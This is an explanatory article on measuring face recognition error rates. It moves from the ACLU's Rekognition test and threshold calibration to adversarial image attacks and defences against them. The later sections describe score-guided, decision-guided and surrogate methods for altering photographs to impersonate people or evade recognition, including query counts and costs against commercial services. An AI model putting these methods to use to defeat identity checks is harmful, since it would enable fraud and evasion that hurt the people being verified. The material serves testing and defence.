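Snow reported that nearly 40% of the false matches (11 of 28) were of people of colour, who made up only 20% of Congress. Six of the 28 belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis.

Non-white members of Congress accounted for 39% of the errors (11 of 28). Gizmodo Australia mistakenly reported this share as their error rate. If 20% of the 535 members were people of colour, the error rate was 10.3% for them (11 of 107) and 4.0% for white members (17 of 428).

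Could a gap this large be luck? The simplest model gives each of the 28 false matches a 20% chance of falling on a person of colour, whatever happened with the others. One would then expect 5.6 such matches on average, and the chance of getting 11 or more is

P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(28, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁸⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to 28, which is about 0.015

Here C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k matches out of 28. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. That figure is sensitive to how the ACLU classified individual members. It would be 3.9% with 10 people of colour among the 28, and 0.5% with 12.

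A low probability makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the recognition model works less well on people of colour. The calculation doesn't account for who is in the gallery, and a person is more likely to match a stranger if the gallery holds many people who look like them.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Divide everybody into two groups, white people and people of colour, and suppose that false matches happen only within a group and at the same low rate in both. If q is the share of people of colour in the gallery, their expected share of the false matches is approximately

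0.2q / [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)]

| People of colour in the gallery | Their expected share of false matches |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 72% | 39% |

With a gallery that was 72% people of colour, a model that treated both groups identically would produce the ACLU's result. With a gallery that was 20% people of colour, the same model would produce only 6%, and the ACLU's 39% would be evidence of a much bigger bias than the binomial calculation suggests. The calculation can therefore err in either direction, and without knowing the make-up of the gallery nobody can tell which. (Real false matches do cross group lines, and "people of colour" covers people who look nothing like each other, so the true effect is probably weaker than in the table.)

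Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, argues that Washington County's arrest database probably over-represents people of colour, because the police are more likely to arrest them even where crime rates are comparable. The ACLU's gallery may have had the same slant. If so, the gallery, rather than the recognition model, would account for part of the inequality in the results, but a police force searching a similar gallery would get similarly unequal results. Wood had criticised the gallery, but Biometric Update pointed out that Amazon gave no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake.

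The simple model also leaves out possible differences in the quality of the members' photographs. In addition, one arrest photograph may have matched several members, in which case the 28 results were not independent. To separate a fault in the recognition model from an effect of the gallery, a tester needs controlled measurements in which the identity of the person in every photograph is known.

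### What the police used, and what Amazon advises now

Most of the public evidence about police thresholds comes from Washington County. Route Fifty (2017) described the county's system as matching suspects with "no less than 80 percent accuracy", which confuses a threshold with an accuracy rate but suggests that the office was using the default. A case in Adzima's tutorial also suggests this. After a theft from a hardware store, the office searched for a picture from the checkout camera. Adzima's code allowed up to five hits, but the search returned four, all above 80. One of the men looked familiar, and a detective then found a Facebook photograph of him in the same hoodie as the thief.

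By 2019 the office's practice was apparently looser. Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined* quotes the office's spokesperson as saying, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Daily Herald, found that deputies got five possible matches for every search and didn't see the scores.

If a request omits the threshold, Rekognition still applies the default of 80. At the ACLU's false match rate, a search of 300,000 photographs at that setting would return an average of 0.65 wrong faces. If deputies did get five results every time, somebody had probably set the threshold close to zero. The 0.85 in the tutorial's phone app would have had that effect.

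Most of the faces in a list of five will be the wrong person unless the gallery holds several photographs of the suspect, and all five will be wrong if the suspect isn't in the gallery. The sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it had never regarded the results as matches and that its policy did not let investigators take enforcement action based on a lead alone. If so, how well people choose from the list matters most, and neither the ACLU nor Amazon tested that.

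Adzima tried something similar. A detective sent Adzima's team 20 photographs of people the detective could identify, the team picked the result that looked best for each, and 75% of the picks were correct (15 of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%). Adzima doesn't say whether Rekognition missed the other five people, whether the team picked the wrong face from the list or whether those people were in the gallery at all.

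If the office had followed Amazon's advice, it would have missed some correct matches. Gizmodo describes a slide that the ACLU obtained through a freedom of information request. The slide shows a correct match with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. One example can't establish how often this happens, but Amazon's rerun provided no evidence of this kind.

Amazon defended its customer, telling Gizmodo that it had worked with the office on the proper use of confidence levels and that police who did not use a threshold of 99 were not using Rekognition irresponsibly. According to POGO, an AWS spokesman spoke positively of police who were willing to accept lower confidence in exchange for more leads, which POGO sees as a reversal of the earlier advice. A low threshold is defensible for a list that a detective reviews, since a false match does less harm there than in a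 camera system that alerts officers on the street. But Amazon had not made that distinction for suspects. In Punke's guidelines, published after Gizmodo's report, Amazon again called for both human review and a threshold of 99 when police try to identify a person of interest.

In June 2020, Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced a halt to all police use, at first for a year. The AWS description of the October 2024 version still lists a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that when the FBI confirmed it was using Rekognition, Amazon denied any violation because the moratorium had only ever applied to police forces conducting criminal investigations.

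The default is still 80. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* gives that figure for searches with a photograph, and AWS's *FaceSearchSettings* gives the same figure for live video, where Rekognition raises any lower setting to 80. In both cases, a customer who wants stricter matching has to choose a higher setting.

In its general guidance, Amazon still recommends a threshold of 99 where accuracy is important, such as in public safety, and insists that police use the results only to narrow down possible matches. AWS gives 95 as an example of a high threshold for identity checks and mentions 80 for photo collections. It advises customers to choose a threshold by collecting representative pairs of their own photographs, labelling each pair as the same person or different people, and trying thresholds until the error rates are acceptable.

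## Setting the threshold by a measured false match rate

Measurement scientists recommend a more exact version of AWS's advice to try several thresholds. The operator first decides how often the system may accept a stranger, then finds the threshold that gives this false match rate (FMR) on a stated set of people and photographs. Without this measurement, the operator knows where a threshold of 80 or 99 falls on the vendor's scale but not what FMR it gives.

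Fixing the FMR first also makes products comparable. Suppose that at their default thresholds product A has an FMR of one in 1,000 and an FNMR of 1%, while product B has an FMR of one in 100,000 and an FNMR of 3%. Nobody can tell from these figures which is better, because A may simply have a looser default. If A's FNMR rises to 5% once its threshold is strict enough for an FMR of one in 100,000, B is the better product at that rate. (A may still be better at one in 1,000.)

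### Reading the threshold off the impostor scores

The tester scores N impostor pairs and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. The number of false matches to allow, k, is N times the chosen FMR, rounded down. The tester then sets the threshold just above the score in position k + 1.

The toy system has ten impostor pairs, so a target false match rate of 10% allows one false match. The second-highest impostor score is 74, so the threshold goes just above 74, regardless of the genuine scores. Two of the ten genuine pairs, at 71 and 62, fall below it, so the FNMR is 20%.

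### How NIST tests software it cannot read

Companies send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on its own collections of photographs. The method requires only scores, so NIST doesn't need to know how a model works. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002), a guide that predates modern face recognition, calls this a technology evaluation. The developers must not have seen the photographs beforehand, and the photographs are fixed so others can repeat the test.

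In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that its overall false match rate is one in 100,000, then measures the false non-match rate by comparing medium-quality airport photographs with high-quality portraits.

Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises NIST's one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026, when the table listed 451 developers with one algorithm each. Neurotechnology competes in the test, but the figures below are for the best developer in each row and the median developer.

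| Photographs compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
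| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

If a border check compared two border photographs of each of 100,000 honest travellers, the best algorithm would wrongly reject about 280 of them and the median one about 4,700. Biometric Update lists QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate developers. The gap between products was already known in 2018, when Grother told NIST's news service, after a test of search software on 26.6 million photographs, that there was still "a very wide spread of capability across the industry".

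The kiosk row has the highest FNMR even though its FMR is ten times higher than in the border rows. Kiosks take photographs without an operator, and many of the photographs show a face tilted downwards, partly cropped or with other people behind it. Interpreting an FNMR therefore requires a description of the photographs as well as the FMR.

The measured FMR also depends on which impostor pairs are compared. According to Neurotechnology, NIST's comparisons leave out pairs of different sexes. In a collection that is half men and half women, about half of all pairs are mixed. If mixed pairs never produced a false match, leaving them out would roughly double the measured FMR at the same threshold. A tester who included them would therefore get a lower threshold for the same nominal rate.

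### What a report has to state

The international standards for such tests are the ISO/IEC 19795 series. The first part, *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021), sets requirements for planning, running and reporting a test. Its reporting clauses cover test details, summary statistics, error rates and how performance varies across factors, and another clause covers the uncertainty of the estimates. The second part (ISO/IEC, 2007) calls for a full description of the test's objectives, environment, population and procedures.

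Reports must also cover failures to enrol a person or to extract usable features from a photograph. Otherwise a product could improve its error rates by refusing difficult photographs. Mansfield and Wayman give the example of stricter quality control, which can reduce both false matches and false non-matches but leaves more people without a usable photograph.

At a minimum, a reader needs the software version, the threshold, both error rates with their intervals, the number of people and pairs used to measure each rate, and a description of the photographs.

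### How many pairs are enough

If a test of n independent pairs produces no false matches, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true FMR is about 3/n, which Mansfield and Wayman call the Rule of 3. For 300 pairs this gives 1%, close to the 0.99% calculated earlier. Supporting an FMR of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million pairs without a false match. A system that only just meets this target, with a true FMR of exactly one in a million, would fail the test 95% of the time.

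The Rule of 3 gives only an upper limit. To estimate the rate itself, Mansfield and Wayman recommend the Rule of 30. With at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. A margin of 50% requires only 11 errors, and a margin of 10% requires 260. An annex to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1:2006* (2006), the British publication of the ISO/IEC standard's first edition, includes both rules.

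Comparing everybody with everybody else supplies pairs quickly, because G people with one photograph each give G(G − 1)/2 pairs:

| Target FMR | Pairs for the Rule of 3 | People who supply them | Pairs for the Rule of 30 | People who supply them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 3,000 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 78 | 30,000 | 246 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 246 | 300,000 | 776 |
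| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 776 | 3 million | 2,450 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2,450 | 30 million | 7,747 |

The numbers of people are too low, because both rules assume independent pairs and these pairs share faces. Three million fully independent pairs would require six million people, each appearing in only one pair.

### A calibration with 4,096 people

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, needed thresholds for an FMR of one in a million on four open-source models. The standard tests on *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), CFP-FP and AgeDB each have only 3,000 to 3,500 impostor pairs, enough to measure an FMR down to about one in 1,000. Kim and colleagues therefore used CASIA-WebFace, which has 490,623 photographs of 10,572 people. They chose it partly to avoid photographs the models had trained on.

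They drew 4,096 people at random, took one photograph of each and compared all of them:

4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs

An FMR of one in a million allows 8.39 false matches, so the eight or nine highest scores out of more than eight million determine the threshold. Eight false matches are too few even for the 50% margin. If the pairs were independent, eight would be compatible with a true FMR from about 0.4 to 1.9 in a million.

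Kim and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the thresholds. This reduces the influence of any single draw but doesn't produce 8.4 billion independent pairs, because all the draws come from the same 10,572 people and any two draws share about 1,590 of them. If CASIA-WebFace contains unusually many look-alikes, the average threshold will be too high however many draws it includes.

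For their ArcFace model, the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.142 at an FMR of one in 100 and 0.198 at one in 1,000. The next table gives the stricter thresholds and the share of genuine pairs in each standard collection that fell below them.

| FMR on CASIA-WebFace | Threshold | FNMR on LFW | FNMR on CFP-FP | FNMR on AgeDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.253 | 0.30% | 1.66% | 4.27% |
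| 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 | 0.37% | 2.71% | 6.57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.542 | 5.53% | 46.40% | 65.77% |

Each tenfold reduction in the FMR raises the threshold by about 0.06, except the last, which raises it by 0.23. If the earlier trend had continued, the last threshold would be about 0.37. The other three models show a similar jump.

One likely cause is labelling errors. If the same person appears in the collection under two names, a genuine pair is counted as an impostor pair. A cosine of 0.542 looks like a genuine pair's score, since nearly half of the genuine pairs in CFP-FP fall below it. The 10,572 people form 55.9 million pairs of names, and if only 56 of these were the same person, an average draw would contain about eight of them, enough to fill nearly all the places that determine the threshold. Siblings and other close look-alikes could have the same effect, and the thresholds alone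 don't show which was the cause.

If labelling errors are the cause, the true threshold for a false match rate of one in a million is lower than 0.542, and Kim and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to their test images than they intended.

Tests at very low error rates are generally vulnerable to wrong identity labels. Mansfield and Wayman warned that data collection errors can easily outnumber the device's own errors. NIST had this problem with genuine pairs. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that a new mugshot database with more reliable identity labels gave substantially lower FNMRs than NIST had previously reported. A tester can reduce the risk by checking the labels of the few highest-scoring impostor pairs.

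### Pairs that share a face

In a full comparison of 4,096 people, each face appears in 4,095 pairs. If one person has a very common sort of face, many of that person's pairs will score high. The outcomes are then correlated, and the test contains less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

The size of the effect follows from counting. Each pair shares a face with 2(G − 2) others. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs that share a face, the variance of the measured FMR is

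[FMR × (1 − FMR) / N] × [1 + 2(G − 2)ρ]

where N is the number of pairs. The first bracket is the variance for independent pairs, and the second shows how much the overlap increases it. For 4,096 people, 2(G − 2) is 8,188, so even a tiny correlation can matter.

Suppose that all false matches occur among one tenth of the people, who resemble each other. At an FMR of one in 1,000, ρ is about 0.009 and the second bracket is about 75, so the correct interval is almost nine times as wide as one that ignores the overlap. At one in a million, ρ is about 0.000009 and the interval barely changes. If the false matches were confined to one person in a hundred, the correct interval at one in a million would be about a third wider than one that ignores the overlap. So for a test like Kim and colleagues', the small number of pairs above the threshold is probably a bigger problem than the overlap, unless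 the false matches involve very few people.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, compared six ways of calculating a confidence interval for an error rate. In one simulation, they tested two algorithms, both with a true FMR of 10%, on 50 artificial people with five images each. Three of the six methods produced intervals that could lead a tester to conclude wrongly that one algorithm was worse.

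Low error rates are a separate problem, because the textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width when a test finds no errors. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, also fails then, because resampling data without errors never produces one. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which keeps a reasonable width when the measured rate is near zero, with its variance adjusted for shared faces. It was the only one of the six methods that reached the intended 95% coverage both with shared faces and with low error rates.

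Testers need not discard overlapping pairs. Mansfield and Wayman report that a full cross-comparison gives a smaller uncertainty than using each person once, even though the pairs are correlated. They advise testers to recruit as many people as they can before collecting more samples from each, because ten pairs from each of a hundred people are less useful than one pair from each of a thousand.

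### Objections to the method

A threshold may give a different FMR on a population other than the one that supplied the impostor pairs. In Kim and colleagues' figures, the ArcFace threshold for an FMR of one in 100 was 0.142 on CASIA-WebFace but 0.179 on AgeDB, so a tester who used the first threshold on AgeDB would get more false matches than intended. At one in 1,000, the CASIA-WebFace threshold was the higher of the two, 0.198 against 0.181. Kim and colleagues argue that their thresholds are probably conservative because CASIA-WebFace often gave similar or stricter ones at these two rates, but that is weak evidence about a rate a thousand times lower. An overall FMR can also hide large differences between demographic groups.

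It is best to measure the false match rate on people and photographs like those the system will process. The measured rate may not hold for others, but a default threshold with no stated false match rate has the same weakness, and there it is hidden.

An outsider testing a commercial service may be unable to gather millions of pairs. Parlayıcı and colleagues had only 300 for Rekognition. Cost need not be the obstacle, though. Kim and colleagues give Rekognition's price as $0.001 per call, so three million single comparisons would cost about $3,000. One search of a collection costs the same as one comparison but can return 4,096 scores, so a tester could compare 4,096 people with each other for about $4 in searches, plus the cost of enrolling them.

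The ACLU's test of Rekognition was large enough to find the threshold for an FMR of one in a million. That rate would allow 13 false matches among the test's 13.4 million comparisons, and at least 28 pairs scored 80 or more. The ACLU could therefore have read the threshold for its own gallery and photographs from the scores that Rekognition returned at the default setting. Some caution is necessary because a product may score faces differently in a search than in a single comparison, and NIST insists on separate tests for search.

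It is harder to find thousands of correctly labelled people who resemble the system's users, and some products don't return scores at all. For these, Mansfield and Wayman advise repeating the test at several security settings. If people use the system live, each of them must try every setting, because someone whom the system accepts at a strict setting may fail at a lenient one with a worse photograph. (With stored photographs this can't happen.)

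A tester with too few pairs can also extrapolate. ASN's *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes a standard for estimating FMRs from small samples by fitting a statistical model of extreme values, which extends the pattern of the highest observed scores to scores that nobody has observed. Extrapolation can be far off when thresholds jump, as Kim and colleagues' did. Extending the trend from their first four would give a threshold far below the one they measured. Extrapolation might have avoided the effect of a few wrong labels, but it would have missed real look-alikes if they produced the highest scores.

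The most serious objection is that attackers don't pick strangers at random. At an FMR of one in a million, an attacker who could choose the highest-scoring of 1,000 ordinary strangers would have about a one in 1,000 chance of a false match with the target, without altering a photograph. Kim and colleagues calibrated their thresholds to test faces built to exceed them, and many of those faces did.

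ISO/IEC's 2021 performance standard excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. Mansfield and Wayman also left out vulnerability and security testing, which they called "possibly more important" than their own subject. iTeh Standards' *Security evaluation of biometrics* summarises a separate standard for assessing vulnerabilities, which uses the performance standard as reference material. A security test still needs a measured false match rate, because almost any image can impersonate somebody if the threshold is low enough.

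## Letting an adversary choose the test images

Security researchers start with a case that the ISO/IEC performance standard leaves out, in which someone picks or alters a photograph to cause an error. They argue that an error rate on ordinary pairs is almost no help in predicting how well the system resists such a person, so a tester has to search for the images that mislead it.

In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) took 500 genuine pairs and 500 impostor pairs from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. They chose only pairs that three well-known models (SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace) all judged correctly, so every model had an FMR and an FNMR of zero on these pairs. For each pair, they then found an altered photograph that reversed the model's decision. With enough attempts, the alterations became too small for people to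 see.

Let s(x, r) be the similarity score when the tester submits photograph x and the system compares it with photograph r. The FMR at threshold t counts the impostor pairs with s(x, r) ≥ t. An adversarial test measures something else:

impersonation rate at t = share of impostor pairs with s(x′, r) ≥ t for at least one image x′ close enough to x

The tester decides how much an altered image may differ from the original photograph. The unaltered photograph always qualifies, so the impersonation rate can't be lower than the false match rate (FMR). But the FMR sets no upper limit, so a system with an FMR of one in a million could have an impersonation rate of 100%.

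Nobody can calculate the impersonation rate by trying every image. If each of the 37,632 numbers in a crop may rise or fall by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, there are 17³⁷⁶³² possible images, a number with more than 46,000 digits. Trying some of them at random doesn't help much, because recognition networks generally withstand random noise, as Dong and colleagues note. A tester who only added random noise would find few errors and might wrongly call the system secure.

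The tester needs something to guide the search. Even then, a search may fail only because the tester searched badly. The measured success rate is therefore a minimum, and a better search method can raise it later without any change to the product.

### Three ways to search

A tester who can see the similarity scores can improve an attack step by step. Suppose an impostor pair scores 15 on the toy system. The tester changes the photograph slightly and submits it again, keeping the change if the score rises to 17 and discarding it if the score falls to 14. Many small gains can add up to a match. For dodging, the tester keeps the changes that lower the score. More efficient methods use the scores to estimate the gradient, but they also depend on the tester being able to see progress long before the attack succeeds.

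A tester who sees only the system's decisions can't tell whether a small change to the original photograph has brought it closer to fooling the system. Decision-guided searches therefore start with an image that already produces the result the tester wants. For impersonation this is a photograph of the target, and for dodging it can be pure noise. The tester then moves the image step by step towards the original photograph, keeping a step only if the system still gives the wrong answer. The final image looks to a human like the person in the original photograph, but the system matches it to somebody else.

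Purely random steps would waste nearly all the queries. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance that such a step brings the image closer to the original has an upper bound that shrinks with the square of the number of values in the image. Their method therefore biases its steps towards the original photograph and uses the steps that worked to choose later ones.

A decision-guided search starts from an image that already gets the decision the attacker wants, so its success rate is always 100%. The informative result is how much the image still differs from the original after a given number of queries.

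In a surrogate-based test, the tester does the whole search on the surrogate and submits each finished image to the closed system once. Tong, Chen and colleagues chose this design for closed systems in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition against attacks, because repeatedly querying a live system is less practical. They point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that an image that misleads the surrogate will also mislead the target. In their tests, knowing the target's network architecture helped the attacker significantly more than knowing its training photographs.

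### From blurred portraits to commercial services

In the earliest searches, Andy Adler of the University of Ottawa used match scores alone to test vendors' claim that nobody could turn a stored template back into a picture of its owner. Adler (2003) repeatedly modified a candidate picture with an eigenface (a standard pattern of variation among faces) and kept the changes that raised the score. In another paper that year, he reported that the method worked on three recognition algorithms. An average of the resulting pictures was blurred and looked younger than the target, but resembled the target surprisingly well.

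Encrypting the template did not help, because the method needs only the score. Adler later explained that the BioAPI standard for biometric software called for rounding scores to hide small improvements. *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) reported that rounded scores could also be enough, and *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems* confirms that the 2004 method worked on face recognition.

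Adler's pictures did not have to resemble anyone but the target. Later researchers also required the altered image to look like an ordinary photograph of the attacker, or the attacker to look like an ordinary person. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for somebody else. They worked mainly with models whose internals they knew, but also demonstrated a black-box version. Motherboard reported a 90% success rate against Face++ and said that one of the researchers, a white man, had passed for the actress Milla Jovovich.

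Dong and colleagues then asked what an attacker could do with decisions alone. They report the mean squared error (MSE) between the altered and the original image, with colour values from 0 to 1. Multiplying its square root by 255 gives the typical change in levels. For impersonation on ArcFace, the results were:

| Queries per image | Older decision-guided method | Dong and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
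| 1,000 | 36 levels | 12 levels |
| 5,000 | 24 levels | 2.8 levels |
| 10,000 | 8.8 levels | 1.6 levels |
| 100,000 | 1.1 levels | 0.9 levels |

The older method performs almost as well at 100,000 queries, so the better method's advantage is mainly that it needs fewer queries. That matters if each query costs money or attracts attention. At Rekognition's price of $0.001 per call, 10,000 queries would cost $10.

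Dong and colleagues also tested a face comparison service from Tencent. Several of them worked at Tencent, and Dong did most of the work as an intern there. The service returned similarity scores, but they reduced these to a yes or no at a threshold of 90. They ran impersonation searches on ten pairs, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The typical change to an image was 13 levels with their method and about 33 with two older ones. A fourth method found no successful image within the query limit.

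Tencent's service was harder to mislead than the laboratory models, since 10,000 queries achieved about as much there as 1,000 did on ArcFace. The strict threshold may explain part of this, and the service's front end or its model may explain the rest. A test on ten pairs can't distinguish these causes.

For the RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues altered photographs to mislead four open models, which served as surrogates, and then submitted the images to Microsoft's and Tencent's services. The benchmark generally limits changes in this kind of test to 8 levels per colour value. An attacker using this method needs one query per image instead of thousands. On Microsoft's service, at the threshold of 0.326, 76.7% of the dodging images and 65.0% of the impersonation images succeeded. Tencent's service resisted better, but Yang and colleagues still did not consider it reliable for security.

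With full access to ArcFace, including its gradients, they achieved impersonation for half of the pairs with a change of 0.64 levels. Dong and colleagues reached 0.9 levels using only yes-or-no answers. The comparison is rough, because the two groups used different copies of ArcFace and one reports a median and the other an average. Still, hiding both the model and the scores seems to force an attacker to make many queries but to increase the change needed only slightly.

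*Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reduced the number of queries by restricting changes to the face, since background changes contribute little, and by reusing changes from earlier images as starting points. For dodging on an ArcFace model, reaching a typical change of 2.6 levels took an average of 4,275 queries, compared with 6,445 for Dong and colleagues' method. Because of the reuse, the number of queries per image depends on how many images the attacker has already processed.

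### What has to match before two results are comparable

The four tests in this table look similar, but no two of them measure the same thing.

| Test | Tester uses | Aim | Queries per image | Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues, Tencent | Decisions | Impersonation | Up to 10,000 | 90 out of 100 | Typical change of 13 levels |
| Yang and colleagues, Microsoft | Surrogates | Impersonation | 1 | 0.326, best accuracy on ordinary pairs | 65.0% succeed |
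| Byun and colleagues, ArcFace | Decisions | Dodging | Up to 10,000 | Best accuracy on ordinary pairs | Typical change of 1.6 levels |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues, FaceNet | Scores | Dodging | Up to 10,000 | Distance of 1.14 | Up to 100% succeed |

Yang and colleagues generally found impersonation harder than dodging in black-box tests, but when the attacker had full access, which was harder depended on the model. A typical pair on ArcFace needed a maximum change of 1.53 levels for dodging and 1.20 for impersonation, while on FaceNet the figures were 1.17 and 1.31. Part of this difference may come from the thresholds, since a stricter threshold makes dodging easier.

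Researchers also chose most of these thresholds to classify as many ordinary pairs correctly as possible, using collections in which half of the pairs are genuine. A bank or a border agency would normally want a much lower FMR than these thresholds give. None of the four tests gives the FMR at its threshold, so an operator can't tell which result applies to its own system.

The same method can give different results on the same kind of model. When Byun and colleagues ran Dong and colleagues' method on their copy of ArcFace, the change needed for impersonation was 2.4 levels after 10,000 queries, compared with 1.6 in the original study. On a collection with more varied head poses, the method needed an average of 4,537 queries to reach a change of 2.6 levels for impersonation, down from 7,323. Byun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each collection, so the threshold as well as the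 photographs may have made the attack easier.

Tong and colleagues want testers to state the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge and aim, and whether the attacker adapts the change to each photograph or uses one pattern for many. This list leaves out the threshold, which matters for all tests, and the query budget, which hardly matters for surrogate-based tests like theirs but decides the outcome of the others.

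### Whether people notice

Researchers limit the change to an image so that people won't notice it, but they usually check only a number such as the typical change per pixel. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested whether people could see the changes. The study ran four score-guided dodging methods on 500 genuine pairs, with a general limit of 10,000 queries. Paid online workers then judged which faces in mixed sets had been altered. Each image was classified by the majority vote of eleven workers.

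In the next table, people would score 50% by guessing. The limit on change is in the study's own units.

| Method | Limit on change | Dodging success | Average queries | People correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 10 | 76.0% | 5,287 | 47% |
| NES | 20 | 99.8% | 2,302 | 60% |
| NES | 50 | 100% | 905 | 82% |
| Bandits | 20 | 99.8% | 1,674 | 54% |
| SimBA | 20 | 97.8% | 4,286 | 59% |
| Square | 20 | 99.8% | 1,121 | 97% |

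In the NES rows, allowing a larger change to the image raised the attack's success rate and cut the number of queries by more than 80%, but people noticed the change. A tester can therefore make a product look weak or strong by choosing how large a change to allow.

The four rows with a limit of 20 show that this limit doesn't determine how easily people spot the images. Bandits and Square had the same success rate, but people spotted Square's images almost every time and did little better than guessing on Bandits'. Square uses the full limit on every image, while other methods stop as soon as they succeed.

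Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no method reached 100% success while escaping human detection. Their figures only narrowly support this. Bandits succeeded on 99.8% of the pairs, and workers judged 54% of 100 rated images correctly, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%, so they may have been guessing. The workers had also seen a heavily altered example first and knew that some faces were fakes. A clerk who processes hundreds of applications without that warning would probably notice less.

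The visibility of a change matters more in some attacks than in others. Somebody who alters holiday photographs to avoid face search wants them to look good. If only a computer compares the images, an impersonator has no reason to hide the change, and could often just submit an unaltered photograph of the target, which is the image a decision-guided search starts from. Keeping the change small becomes important when a person also looks at the photograph and expects to see the applicant.

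### Rounding or hiding the scores

Services can make these searches harder in several ways, the oldest of which is to reveal less. On the invented S-shaped scale used earlier, cosine similarities of 0.05 and 0.08 give scores of 0.25 and 0.45. If the service rounds scores to whole numbers, both become 0, and an attacker who improves the image from one to the other sees no change. The score first changes from 0 to 1 at a cosine similarity of about 0.085. Coarser rounding widens the ranges over which the attacker sees no change.

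Score-guided attacks seem harder to stop than Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) suggest in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, which says that a service can easily defend against them by truncating its scores or adding noise to them. Adler regenerated faces from rounded scores, and an attacker who can no longer use the scores can switch to a decision-guided search, as Dong and colleagues did by choice. Even when scores are rounded to a yes or no, the answers carry enough information if the attacker can make enough queries.

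*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reports an even stronger attack, which reconstructs a person's template almost exactly from authentication successes and failures alone, then produces a picture of the face. But the attacker must be able to submit many templates directly, whereas customers of a service like Rekognition submit photographs.

Hiding scores also keeps honest testers from plotting the error curve. Because hiding scores mainly slows attackers down, a vendor who does so for security should be able to say how many more queries an attack then needs.

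### Limiting and detecting queries

A limit on queries is more effective against score-guided and decision-guided searches. In Dong and colleagues' ArcFace test, a limit of 1,000 queries would have left the attacker with changes of 12 levels instead of 1.6. A system that locks an account after five failed attempts would stop such searches much earlier. But an online service has customers who legitimately make millions of comparisons, and an attacker can open several accounts.

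The service can instead look for suspicious sequences of queries, because an attacker's search produces thousands of nearly identical images. Lee and colleagues' detector first collects queries that resemble each other, then checks whether the model's scores for them are correlated over time. The scores should be correlated in an attack, since each new image depends on the scores for earlier ones. Similar pictures from a security camera should not produce this correlation.

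Lee and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of general images such as animals and vehicles, not on faces. They hid the first 50 queries of each attack among about 7,000 harmless images and tried five attack methods. Blacklight, an earlier detector, served as the comparison:

| Collection | Detector | Attack queries detected | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
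| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

On average, the new detector identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, far fewer than the thousands of queries in the face recognition studies. When the attackers added noise to disguise their queries, none succeeded within 50,000 queries. But each of these tests used only 20 images per collection, so the true success rate in any one test could be as high as 14%.

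A false positive rate of 6% would be a serious problem for a large service. If it means that 6% of harmless queries raise an alarm, a service with a million harmless queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms. Lee and colleagues did better with separate sequences of 50 images, flagging all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones on each collection.

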